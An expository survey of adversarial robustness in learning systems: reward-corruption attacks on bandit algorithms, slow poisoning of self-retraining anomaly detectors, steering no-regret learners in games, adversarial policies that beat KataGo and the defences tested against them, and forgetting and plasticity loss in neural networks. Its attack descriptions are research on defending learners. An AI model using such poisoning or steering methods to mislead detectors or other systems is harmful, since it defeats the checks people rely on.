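UCB is deterministic, so anyone who knows its history can work out its next choice. An attacker who has to prepare false rewards in advance can therefore limit them to the mornings when the caterer will order from A. Epsilon-greedy makes some orders at random, so the same attacker cannot know in advance when they will go to A. To spoil the 500 random orders from A over 10,000 mornings, it has to plan false entries across all 10,000, about 2,000 in total. An attacker who sees each order first needs only 100.

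Choosing at random is not enough to protect a learner. Thompson sampling also does this, picking each arm according to the probability that it is the best. Zimmert and Seldin built an environment in which the gaps between the arms stay fixed while the overall level of rewards rises and falls. Thompson sampling and UCB1 both had almost linear regret there, while Zimmert and Seldin's own algorithm had logarithmic regret.

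Random exploration can backfire against an attacker who sees the learner's choice before tampering with the reward. Many randomised algorithms, including Zimmert and Seldin's, divide the reward from a chosen arm by the probability of choosing it, so that rarely tried arms get a fair estimate. If the learner chooses an arm with probability 0.01, a false reward from that arm is multiplied by 100. The attacker can do nothing in most rounds and use its limited tampering budget only when the learner chooses such an arm, as Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*.

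An attacker who sees the learner's choice also needs fewer false entries to hide a good arm. Suppose the caterer has ten suppliers, one always punctual and nine always late. An attacker who must commit in advance needs a false entry for the good supplier every morning, so 20 false entries hide it for 20 mornings. An attacker who sees the order needs one only when the caterer picks the good supplier. If the caterer tries all ten equally often, 20 false entries last about 200 mornings, and the caterer loses about 180 punctual deliveries instead of 18.

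So the unavoidable loss against this stronger attacker is of order $KC$. Di and Gu's algorithm nearly matches this in a more general setting, where each arm's reward is a linear function of $d$ features. It limits the influence of each reward without dividing by the arm's probability, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC$ up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm requires $C$ as an input. Di and Gu leave open how to reach the corresponding rate efficiently when the set of actions is very large.

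*Beyond Reward Suppression* points out that work on defences usually assumes the weaker attacker, while work on attacks usually assumes the stronger one. This mismatch matters in practice. For example, Lykouris and colleagues motivate their model with click fraud, in which a bot triggers a competitor's advertisement and then doesn't click on it. But the bot sees which advertisement appears before deciding whether to click, so it has more power than their model allows.

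### Robustness against tracking

Corruption-robust learners treat an unexpected run of rewards as possible tampering, while learners built for changing environments treat it as a sign that the environment has changed. Mathematically, the two problems overlap a good deal. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes corruption as a special case of non-stationarity, so methods for changing environments apply to it, though with weaker guarantees than specialised methods. Conversely, *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) treats a particular kind of drift as a stationary problem with corrupted inputs. Neither reformulation gives a learner a way to determine whether an observed change is real or the result of tampering.

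Suppose A has always been on time, and the caterer wants a rule that picks the better supplier even if someone falsifies any 20 entries in the log. A then starts to deliver late every day. After 20 late deliveries, the log is identical to one in which A is still on time and an attacker has falsified 20 entries. The rule has to stay with A if the entries are false, so it also stays with A when the deliveries really are late, and it cannot react before the 21st late delivery. In general, a rule that gives the right answer despite any $C$ false observations cannot respond to a change until about $C$ observations reflect it.

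The delay is longer when the changes are less extreme. If A falls from 80 to 40 per cent, an attacker can imitate the fall by falsifying only four entries in ten, so a budget of 20 false entries covers about 50 orders. The CUSUM detector, which assumes the log is accurate, needed about 24 orders. If B improves from 60 to 95 per cent, the same budget covers about 57 orders. A caterer that orders from B on one morning in twenty would take over 1,100 mornings to place that many.

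An attacker with a fixed budget eventually runs out, but one who can falsify any 10 per cent of entries indefinitely can make both suppliers look 70 per cent punctual for ever, and no amount of data will reveal which is better. Accordingly, Gupta and colleagues' bound for an attacker who contaminates each round with probability $\eta$ includes a term that grows like $\eta T$. The caterer needs evidence that the attacker cannot alter. For example, if the kitchen keeps its own signed receipts, checking a handful of late entries against them would settle the question in a day.

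When a learner forgets old data, an attacker needs more false entries to mislead it for a long time but fewer to mislead it briefly. With a window of 100 mornings, sliding-window UCB orders from A about 11 times in every 100 mornings even if all of A's deliveries appear late. The attacker then needs about 870 false entries over 10,000 mornings instead of 36, and their effect is gone 100 mornings after the last one. But a full window holds only about 71 deliveries from A, so 15 false entries can pull their average below B's. In a lifetime record of 500 deliveries, it would take about 100.

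### Slow poisoning of a detector that updates itself

Some attacks depend on the learner's updates. An anomaly detector builds a model of normal behaviour from past data and flags whatever departs from it. If the detector keeps retraining on data it has accepted, an attacker may be able to shift the model gradually, in steps too small to be flagged, until the detector accepts behaviour it would once have rejected.

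In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested ways to poison a detector of unusual traffic in backbone networks, which carry data between regions, and developed a defence. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, then flagged whatever those patterns did not explain. An attacker who can add traffic during training can influence which patterns the detector finds.

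The effect of memory is easier to calculate for a simpler detector, which accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of past points. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives the best attack on this kind of detector and limits on what the attack can achieve. Suppose the average is computed from 1,000 points, and an attacker wants to move it by five times the radius. If the detector keeps all its data, the attacker needs about 147,000 points, because each new point moves the average less than the last. If the detector keeps only 1,000 points and each new one replaces a typical old one, the attacker needs about 5,000.

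Both figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Honest data pulls the average back, so if the attacker supplies a third of the accepted points, the average settles at most half a radius from where it should be, with either kind of memory.

Robust statistics offers another protection, estimates that a minority of bad data cannot move far. The simplest is the median. If a third of the points in a window are false, the median still falls within the middle half of the honest points, however extreme the false ones are. The median also follows a genuine shift more slowly than an average, which begins to move with the first new point. The median of 1,000 points stays within the range of the old data until about half of the points are new.

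## Does adapting to an opponent make a system easier to beat?

An opponent in a game can mislead a learner without falsifying any rewards, by playing one way while the learner studies it and another way afterwards. A player can protect itself with a fixed strategy that does well enough against everyone, but then it gains little from opponents who play badly. An adaptive player's risk depends on the game and on the player's learning rule. A fixed strategy is also risky if it has an undiscovered weakness, because an attacker can practise against it for as long as it likes.

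### Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player

Suppose a win in rock paper scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who picks each move with equal probability scores 0 on average, whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a fixed average payoff called the value of the game, which is 0 here.

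Exploitability is how far a strategy falls short of that value against the opponent best suited to beat it. If $u(\sigma,\tau)$ is the average payoff of strategy $\sigma$ against strategy $\tau$, and $v$ is the value of the game, then

$$\mathrm{ex}(\sigma)=\max_\tau\,\big(v-u(\sigma,\tau)\big).$$

Uniform play has an exploitability of 0, but it also gains nothing on average against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always playing paper would win half the rounds against this opponent and lose a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. If the opponent then switches to always playing scissors, the player loses every round.

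A player can compromise by putting weight $p$ on "always paper" and the rest on uniform play. This gains $0.25p$ a round and has an exploitability of $p$. It does better than uniform play on average only if the chance that the opponent has switched to scissors is below 20 per cent.

There is a better compromise. The uniform part of the mixture still plays scissors, which is the worst reply to somebody who favours rock. A player who drops scissors and keeps some rock as protection gains twice as much for the same risk:

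| Strategy | Gain per round against the biased opponent | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| "Always paper" with weight 1/3, otherwise uniform | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

Gaining the first 0.167 raises exploitability by 0.333, and gaining the remaining 0.083 raises it by another 0.667. A cautious player can therefore get about two-thirds of the available gain with a third of the added exploitability.

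### The same trade-off in poker

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, describe a general way to find such compromises, called the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows the player's model of them in a fraction $q$ of games and does as much damage as possible in the rest. The response is the player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game. Johanson and colleagues prove that no equally or less exploitable strategy earns more against the model.

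In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response is to play all three moves equally often if $q$ is below 2/3, to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third if $q$ is between 2/3 and 8/9, and to always play paper if $q$ is above 8/9. If $q$ is 3/4, the player gains at least 0.04 a round on average, however the opponent plays the other quarter of the rounds.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand; a player who always folds loses 750. They first computed approximate best responses to seven poker programs, typically after recording five million hands by each. These responses won heavily against the programs they were built for but did badly against others. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 a hand against it but lost between 305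 and 701 a hand to each of the seven other programs in the tournament. The six other best responses all lost to A60.

They then computed restricted Nash responses, choosing $q$ so that each had an exploitability of about 100. The results for four of the programs, next to those of a strategy close to equilibrium, were:

| Opponent | Best response to it | Restricted response to it | Near-equilibrium strategy |
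| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 |

Limiting exploitability reduced winnings by about three quarters against the two weakest programs and by almost nothing against S1399. The restricted response to A60 never lost more than 45 to any other program and averaged 78 against the whole field, compared with 56 for the near-equilibrium strategy and −142 for the best response to A60.

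Even very small differences between opponents affect how much a best response wins. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it ran. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted responses to S1399 and S1239 won 105 and 111 respectively against S1239.

In a final test, a player used UCB1 to choose among four ready-made responses during matches of 1,000 hands. Two of its opponents had not been used to build the responses. When choosing among restricted responses, the player won more from these two than the near-equilibrium strategy did, but it did poorly when choosing among best responses. An adaptive player loses much less while exploring if every response it can try is reasonably safe.

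### Can a player exploit an opponent without any risk?

A player using a restricted response accepts a limited loss. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied "safe exploitation", in which a player tries to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing an expected payoff of at least the value of the game.

Such a player can take a risk only after the opponent has made a mistake that lowers the opponent's expected payoff even against equilibrium play. No such mistake exists in rock-paper-scissors, because every choice earns 0 on average against uniform play. The player therefore never has a surplus to risk, and its first departure from uniform play breaks the guarantee. A run of lucky wins doesn't create a surplus, because the player's expected payoff is still 0.

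If the opponent can also forfeit a round, each forfeit gives the player a full point that the opponent did not have to give up under equilibrium play. After one forfeit, the player can play "always paper" for one round and still expect to break even at worst. The surplus serves the same purpose as the caterer's savings under a conservative bandit rule. Poker allows many such mistakes, which is how the near-equilibrium strategy beat A60 by 93 without adapting.

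In large games, players usually have only an approximate equilibrium to start from, so they cannot guarantee the game's exact value. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023) therefore requires only that the adapting player do no worse than the worst case of its initial strategy.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the player exploits its opponent well. In *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) use a search during play to try to balance safety against gains when the model of the opponent may be wrong. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that this approach may not always guarantee safety or increase gains, and that most other methods achieve only one of the two aims.

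### How an opponent can steer a predictable learner

A player can also adapt without modelling its opponent, by running a no-regret algorithm, whose regret against the best *fixed* action grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. This protects the player in a zero-sum game. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that the opponent's average payoff can then exceed the value of the game only by an amount that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

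Outside zero-sum games, an opponent can do much better. Deng and colleagues call the opponent the optimizer and give an example in which it chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. The first number in each cell is the optimizer's payoff and the second is the learner's (they leave the 0.1 as an unspecified small number):

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
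| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer could earn if it announced how often it would play each row and kept to it, and the learner chose its best reply. Here that value is 0. The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, and if the optimizer plays Bottom half the time or less, it gains nothing on average from Right.

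The optimizer can earn almost 1 per round by changing its behaviour over time. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always chooses the column with the highest total payoff so far, including what that column would have earned in rounds when the learner chose something else. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds, and the learner chooses Left. The totals are then 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. The optimizer plays Bottom for the remaining 500 rounds. Left loses 1 a round and falls to 0 after 50 rounds, so the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply and gains 1 a round, but it takes 500 rounds to make up its deficit. The learner therefore stays on Right for the last 450 rounds, and the optimizer collects 900.

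This is belief inertia again, but here the optimizer causes it deliberately. The optimizer can fix its whole plan in advance, without watching the learner. Deng and colleagues prove that the plan works against every "mean-based" algorithm, one that almost never chooses an action whose total payoff so far is clearly behind another's. This class includes common versions of EXP3. Braverman and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2018 for a seller facing a buyer who learns how to bid. If the buyer's algorithm is mean-based, the seller can design an auction that earns more per round than the best single auction could.

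The learner in the example has no regret against the best fixed column. It earned 0 in total, and no single column would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds. What it misses is visible only in the 450 rounds when it chose Right, where Middle would have earned 450 more. Swap regret measures this kind of loss. For each action, it considers the rounds in which the learner chose that action and asks how much more the best replacement would have earned in those rounds:

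$$\max_\pi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t(\pi(a_t))-r_t(a_t)\big),$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the reward of action $a$ in round $t$ and $\pi$ can assign a different replacement to each action.

If the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, the optimizer can no longer beat the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round. In the rounds where the learner chose Right, the optimizer played some mixture of Top and Bottom, and low swap regret means that Right was close to the best reply to that mixture. The optimizer could have announced the same mixture at the start, so by definition it earned at most about the Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same argument applies to the other columns.

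If the learner has only two actions, an ordinary no-regret guarantee is enough to keep an optimizer from gaining order $T$ more than the Stackelberg value over $T$ rounds, because it implies low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that a learner with three or more actions must guarantee low swap regret itself, because for any learner without that guarantee there is some game in which an optimizer gains that much.

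Forgetting old evidence is therefore only a partial defence. If the learner in the example counted only the last 100 rounds, then 50 rounds after the switch it would move on to Middle. The optimizer would earn about 80 from its plan and then lose 900. But this learner's choices are still completely predictable, so it has high swap regret on some sequences of rewards, and an optimizer could exploit it in another game.

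Low swap regret can still leave the optimizer with an advantage. Under mild assumptions, the optimizer can get close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, which is often more than it would earn in a Nash equilibrium. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), its best long-run plan against a no-swap-regret learner is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that the learner's protection can also be slow to take effect, with an example in which the optimizer's payoff falls to the Stackelberg value very slowly. It also notes that games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions.

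### When the opponent reacts to the learner

Swap regret, like ordinary regret, takes the opponent's moves as given, even when an adaptive opponent would have moved differently.

Suppose a learner and an opponent repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. In any single round, the learner earns more by defecting, whatever the opponent does. A no-regret learner must therefore end up defecting almost all the time, earning about 1 a round, whereas always cooperating would have earned it 3.

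Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to capture this loss. The benchmark is the reward the learner would have collected by choosing one action throughout, *including* the opponent's reactions to that action. If $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ is the reward in round $t$ after the choices $a_1,\dots,a_t$, policy regret is

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a,\dots,a)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right].$$

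In the example, it grows by about 2 a round. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner could achieve low ordinary regret by provoking its opponent. If an action always leads to a round in which every choice does equally badly, repeating it keeps regret low because no alternative looks better.

No algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than $T$ against every adaptive opponent. Suppose both of the caterer's suppliers have agreed to always deliver late to any customer who orders from B first, and on time to everyone else. If the caterer places its first order with B with probability 1/2, it loses, on average, about half its on-time deliveries. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because both suppliers would have been equally late on any given morning. The caterer could always start with A, but then it would lose all its on-time deliveries against suppliers who punish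 customers for starting with A. It can't find out in advance which kind it faces, and no later order can reverse the effect of the first.

The problem is easier if the opponent reacts only to the learner's last $m$ choices. Arora and colleagues let the learner repeat each choice for a block of rounds and then update on the block's average reward, as if the block were a single round. Only the first $m$ rounds of a block depend on what the learner did before it. Against the copying opponent, a block of ten rounds of cooperation averages at least 2.7 and a block of defection at most 1.4, so the learner can now discover that cooperation earns a higher reward.

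For a bandit problem with a fixed number of arms, this method has policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. With two arms, rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 rounds and an opponent that remembers one round, using blocks of about ten rounds limits policy regret to about 2,000. Reacting more slowly helps here because a learner that changes its choice every round can't tell which of its choices the opponent is responding to.

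### Adversaries trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. An idealised form of self-play would lead to an equilibrium that no opponent could exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how far KataGo falls short of this.

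Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the weights. Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. They then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

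Training a new adversary against the patched program produced a quite different attack. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo often still estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until one move before the capture. The unpatched KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. It still lost 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware.

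The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues put this at 14 per cent of KataGo's training, while a later study put it at 10 per cent. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

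These win rates are only a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, because a better adversary may exist. But they show that a fixed strategy can be far stronger than any human on average and still be very easy to exploit.

### Three defences against new attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The results for the main attackers were:

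| Defence | New attacker | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defended program's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known attack positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known attack positions, to May 2024 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
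| | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network design | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47 per cent of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found two attacks on the December 2023 version, another ring attack and an unrelated one in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot safely recapture.

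The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's from 91 to 0 per cent at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, starting from an older one. The extra training took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7 per cent of the compute used to train the May 2024 program.

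For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved program. After nine rounds, the program could beat all the earlier attackers as long as it used some search. They attribute this to its training data, which still contained the games from every previous round. The last attacker and two separately trained ones could still beat it. More search cut the win rate of the separately trained attacker in the table from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096.

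This defence also seems to have made the program worse at ordinary Go. The undefended KataGo beat it in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues included more games against attackers than KataGo's developer did, and accepted some loss of normal strength.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The weakness remained, which suggests that the convolutional design had not caused it. The original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against the new program at 512 visits without further training, and a retrained version won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The 467 per cent in the table is misleading because it includes the compute used to train the original adversary. The retraining took about 410 GPU-days, compared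 with 563 for the new program.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause. A program that trains only against itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions, so it may never learn to judge them correctly. A human amateur who took over from the program at the right moment could defend against these attacks almost every time.

Defending against a fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Fixed safeguards on language models also fare worse against attackers who adapt to them. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks. Their results don't settle this, and they did not test the larger KataGo networks whose release began in May 2024. They also cite concurrent work in which a network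 combining both designs was more robust to ring positions, though still vulnerable.

Another option, which the experiments partly tested, is to update the program while the attacker is still learning. While training the ring attacker for the December 2023 program, Tseng and colleagues kept switching its opponent to KataGo's latest release over several months, and the attacker kept up. But those releases were training on older attacks. The attacker's win rate collapsed only once KataGo began training on positions from the attacker's games.

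## Why do neural networks forget old tasks and lose the ability to learn new ones?

Retraining KataGo on positions from a new attack helps only if its network can still learn and keeps the skill it already has. Training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned on earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that after long training it learns a new task worse than a fresh network would. Grossberg's stability-plasticity dilemma covers both problems, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

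Language models can also stop improving under reinforcement learning because their answers become too similar to learn from, a problem known as entropy collapse.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. Different tasks share these weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the current data. If a network has learned task A and is then trained only on data from task B, the training doesn't measure errors on task A, so it can change the weights in ways that make the network much worse at task A.

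Mixing in old data prevents this, but the developer then has to keep data from every past task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed protecting the weights instead. Under their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a network that has learned task A learns task B by minimising

$$E_B(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-a_i)^2.$$

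Here $E_B$ is the error on task B, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $a_i$ is its value after task A. $F_i$, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how sharply task A's error rises if that weight changes. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it pulls harder on weights that matter more to task A. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much task A counts relative to task B.

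Suppose a network has two weights, both at 0 after task A, with $F_1=10$ and $F_2=0.1$. Task B needs them to add up to 1, and its error is half the squared shortfall. Plain gradient descent moves both weights to 0.5, although task A is very sensitive to the first. EWC mostly moves the second:

| Training on task B | Sum of the weights (task B needs 1) | Increase in task A's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
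| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 0.18 | 0.041 |
| EWC, $\lambda=1$ | 0.91 | 0.041 |
| EWC, $\lambda=10$ | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| EWC, $\lambda=100$ | 0.09 | 0.0004 |

For the same amount of forgetting, EWC lets the network learn much more of the new task than a penalty that treats all weights equally. A higher $\lambda$ still preserves old learning at the expense of new learning, so the right value depends on whether task A still matters. If task A is obsolete, a high $\lambda$ makes the network retain outdated knowledge, much as a long window makes a bandit algorithm rely on outdated rewards.

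Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They used permuted MNIST, where each task is to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a new order. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks, and penalising changes to all weights equally kept it from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence and its error rate grew only modestly. The researchers also trained agents on ten Atari games, with human-level play or better earning 1 point per game. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 out of 10, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. EWC computes the $F_i$ when the task changes, so the system has to know or detect when that happens.

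A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC forgets much less than plain training but learns new tasks slightly less efficiently. This inefficiency may grow over time. *NeuMoSync* (2026) reports that EWC shows significant loss of plasticity, and adds a second penalty that pulls the weights towards their initial values to counteract it.

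### How a network loses the ability to learn

The most extensive demonstration of plasticity loss is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, by passing 250 times through 1,200 training images. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network.

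A second experiment separated this failure from forgetting. Dohare and colleagues gave an 18-layer network five new image classes at a time, up to 100, and kept training it on all the old ones. Up to 40 classes, the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same classes. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the retrained network's.

Plasticity loss also occurred when the environment stayed the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Experiments of this kind usually stop at around 3 million steps, too early to see the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both forgetting and plasticity loss, since the robot forgot how to walk well and then could not relearn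 it.

They looked for the cause in networks that had learned hundreds of permuted MNIST tasks, and found three changes that accompanied the decline:

- **Inactive units.** The most common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens on every example, gradient descent no longer changes the weights leading into the unit. At one learning rate, up to 25 per cent of units had died in this way after 800 tasks.
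- **Growing weights.** Large weights can make the error very sensitive to some changes and barely sensitive to others, which slows gradient descent.
- **Less diverse features.** Units increasingly duplicated one another, leaving fewer distinct features to build on.

Dohare and colleagues measure diversity by the effective rank of a layer's outputs,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th independent pattern in those outputs (its singular value divided by the sum of all of them). Four patterns with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one has a share of 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

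These changes don't fully explain plasticity loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity loss worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures.

### Replacing little-used units

Dohare and colleagues tested several common training methods on permuted MNIST, together with a new one of their own, continual backpropagation:

| Method | What it does | Effect on plasticity |
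| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 regularisation | Pulls all weights towards zero | Reduces the loss, but units still die |
| Shrink and Perturb | Also adds random noise to the weights | Nearly prevents the loss if the noise level is right |
| Dropout | Switches off random units | Increases the loss |
| Online normalisation | Rescales the outputs of each layer | Helps at first, then a sharper fall |
| Adam | Adapts the step size for each weight | Severe loss, with about 60% of units dead |
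| Continual backpropagation | Replaces a few little-used units | No decline |

Continual backpropagation keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness. If $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights, the score after each update is

$$u_i\leftarrow 0.99\,u_i+0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|.$$

The algorithm replaces the lowest-scoring units at a very low rate. It gives each new unit random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the unit doesn't immediately affect the network's output. A new unit's score starts at zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while. In the 100-class experiment, it replaced one of the last layer's 512 units about every 200 updates. The network keeps testing new features with little loss of current performance, much as a bandit learner occasionally tries a neglected arm.

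This eliminated plasticity loss in the 100-class experiment. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the network reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125. Its final accuracy was only slightly better, so the benefit was mostly faster learning.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs a continual source of randomness to keep learning. In their own experiments, however, networks trained with L2 regularisation, which adds no randomness, also kept improving over 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Their reinforcement learning results support the conclusion more strongly. L2 alone had to be so strong that the agent got stuck with mediocre behaviour, while weak L2 combined with continual backpropagation worked well in all three simulated robots, although the combination was sensitive to the replacement rate.

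Continual backpropagation does nothing to prevent forgetting. It scores each unit's usefulness on the current data alone, so it may replace a unit that only an old task needs, whereas EWC would protect that unit.

### Do large language models lose plasticity?

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that stores the vocabulary, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained the models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of each, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell.

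At first, training on other languages made most models better at learning Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the one with 83 million parameters. For a model with $P$ parameters, they estimate that it begins after

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Developers already train for longer than that, with 15 trillion tokens for Llama-3-8B, for example. But 7 billion parameters is 22 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and the effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often obscured it.

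Smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so plasticity loss doesn't require abrupt changes of task. The 2024 explanation only partly fits language models. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer were nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined closely, and its share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank for many cycles while learning got worse. *AltNet* (2025) also describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown.

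Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related effect in OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset), a version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was up to 3 per cent worse on the target task. They did not find this in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

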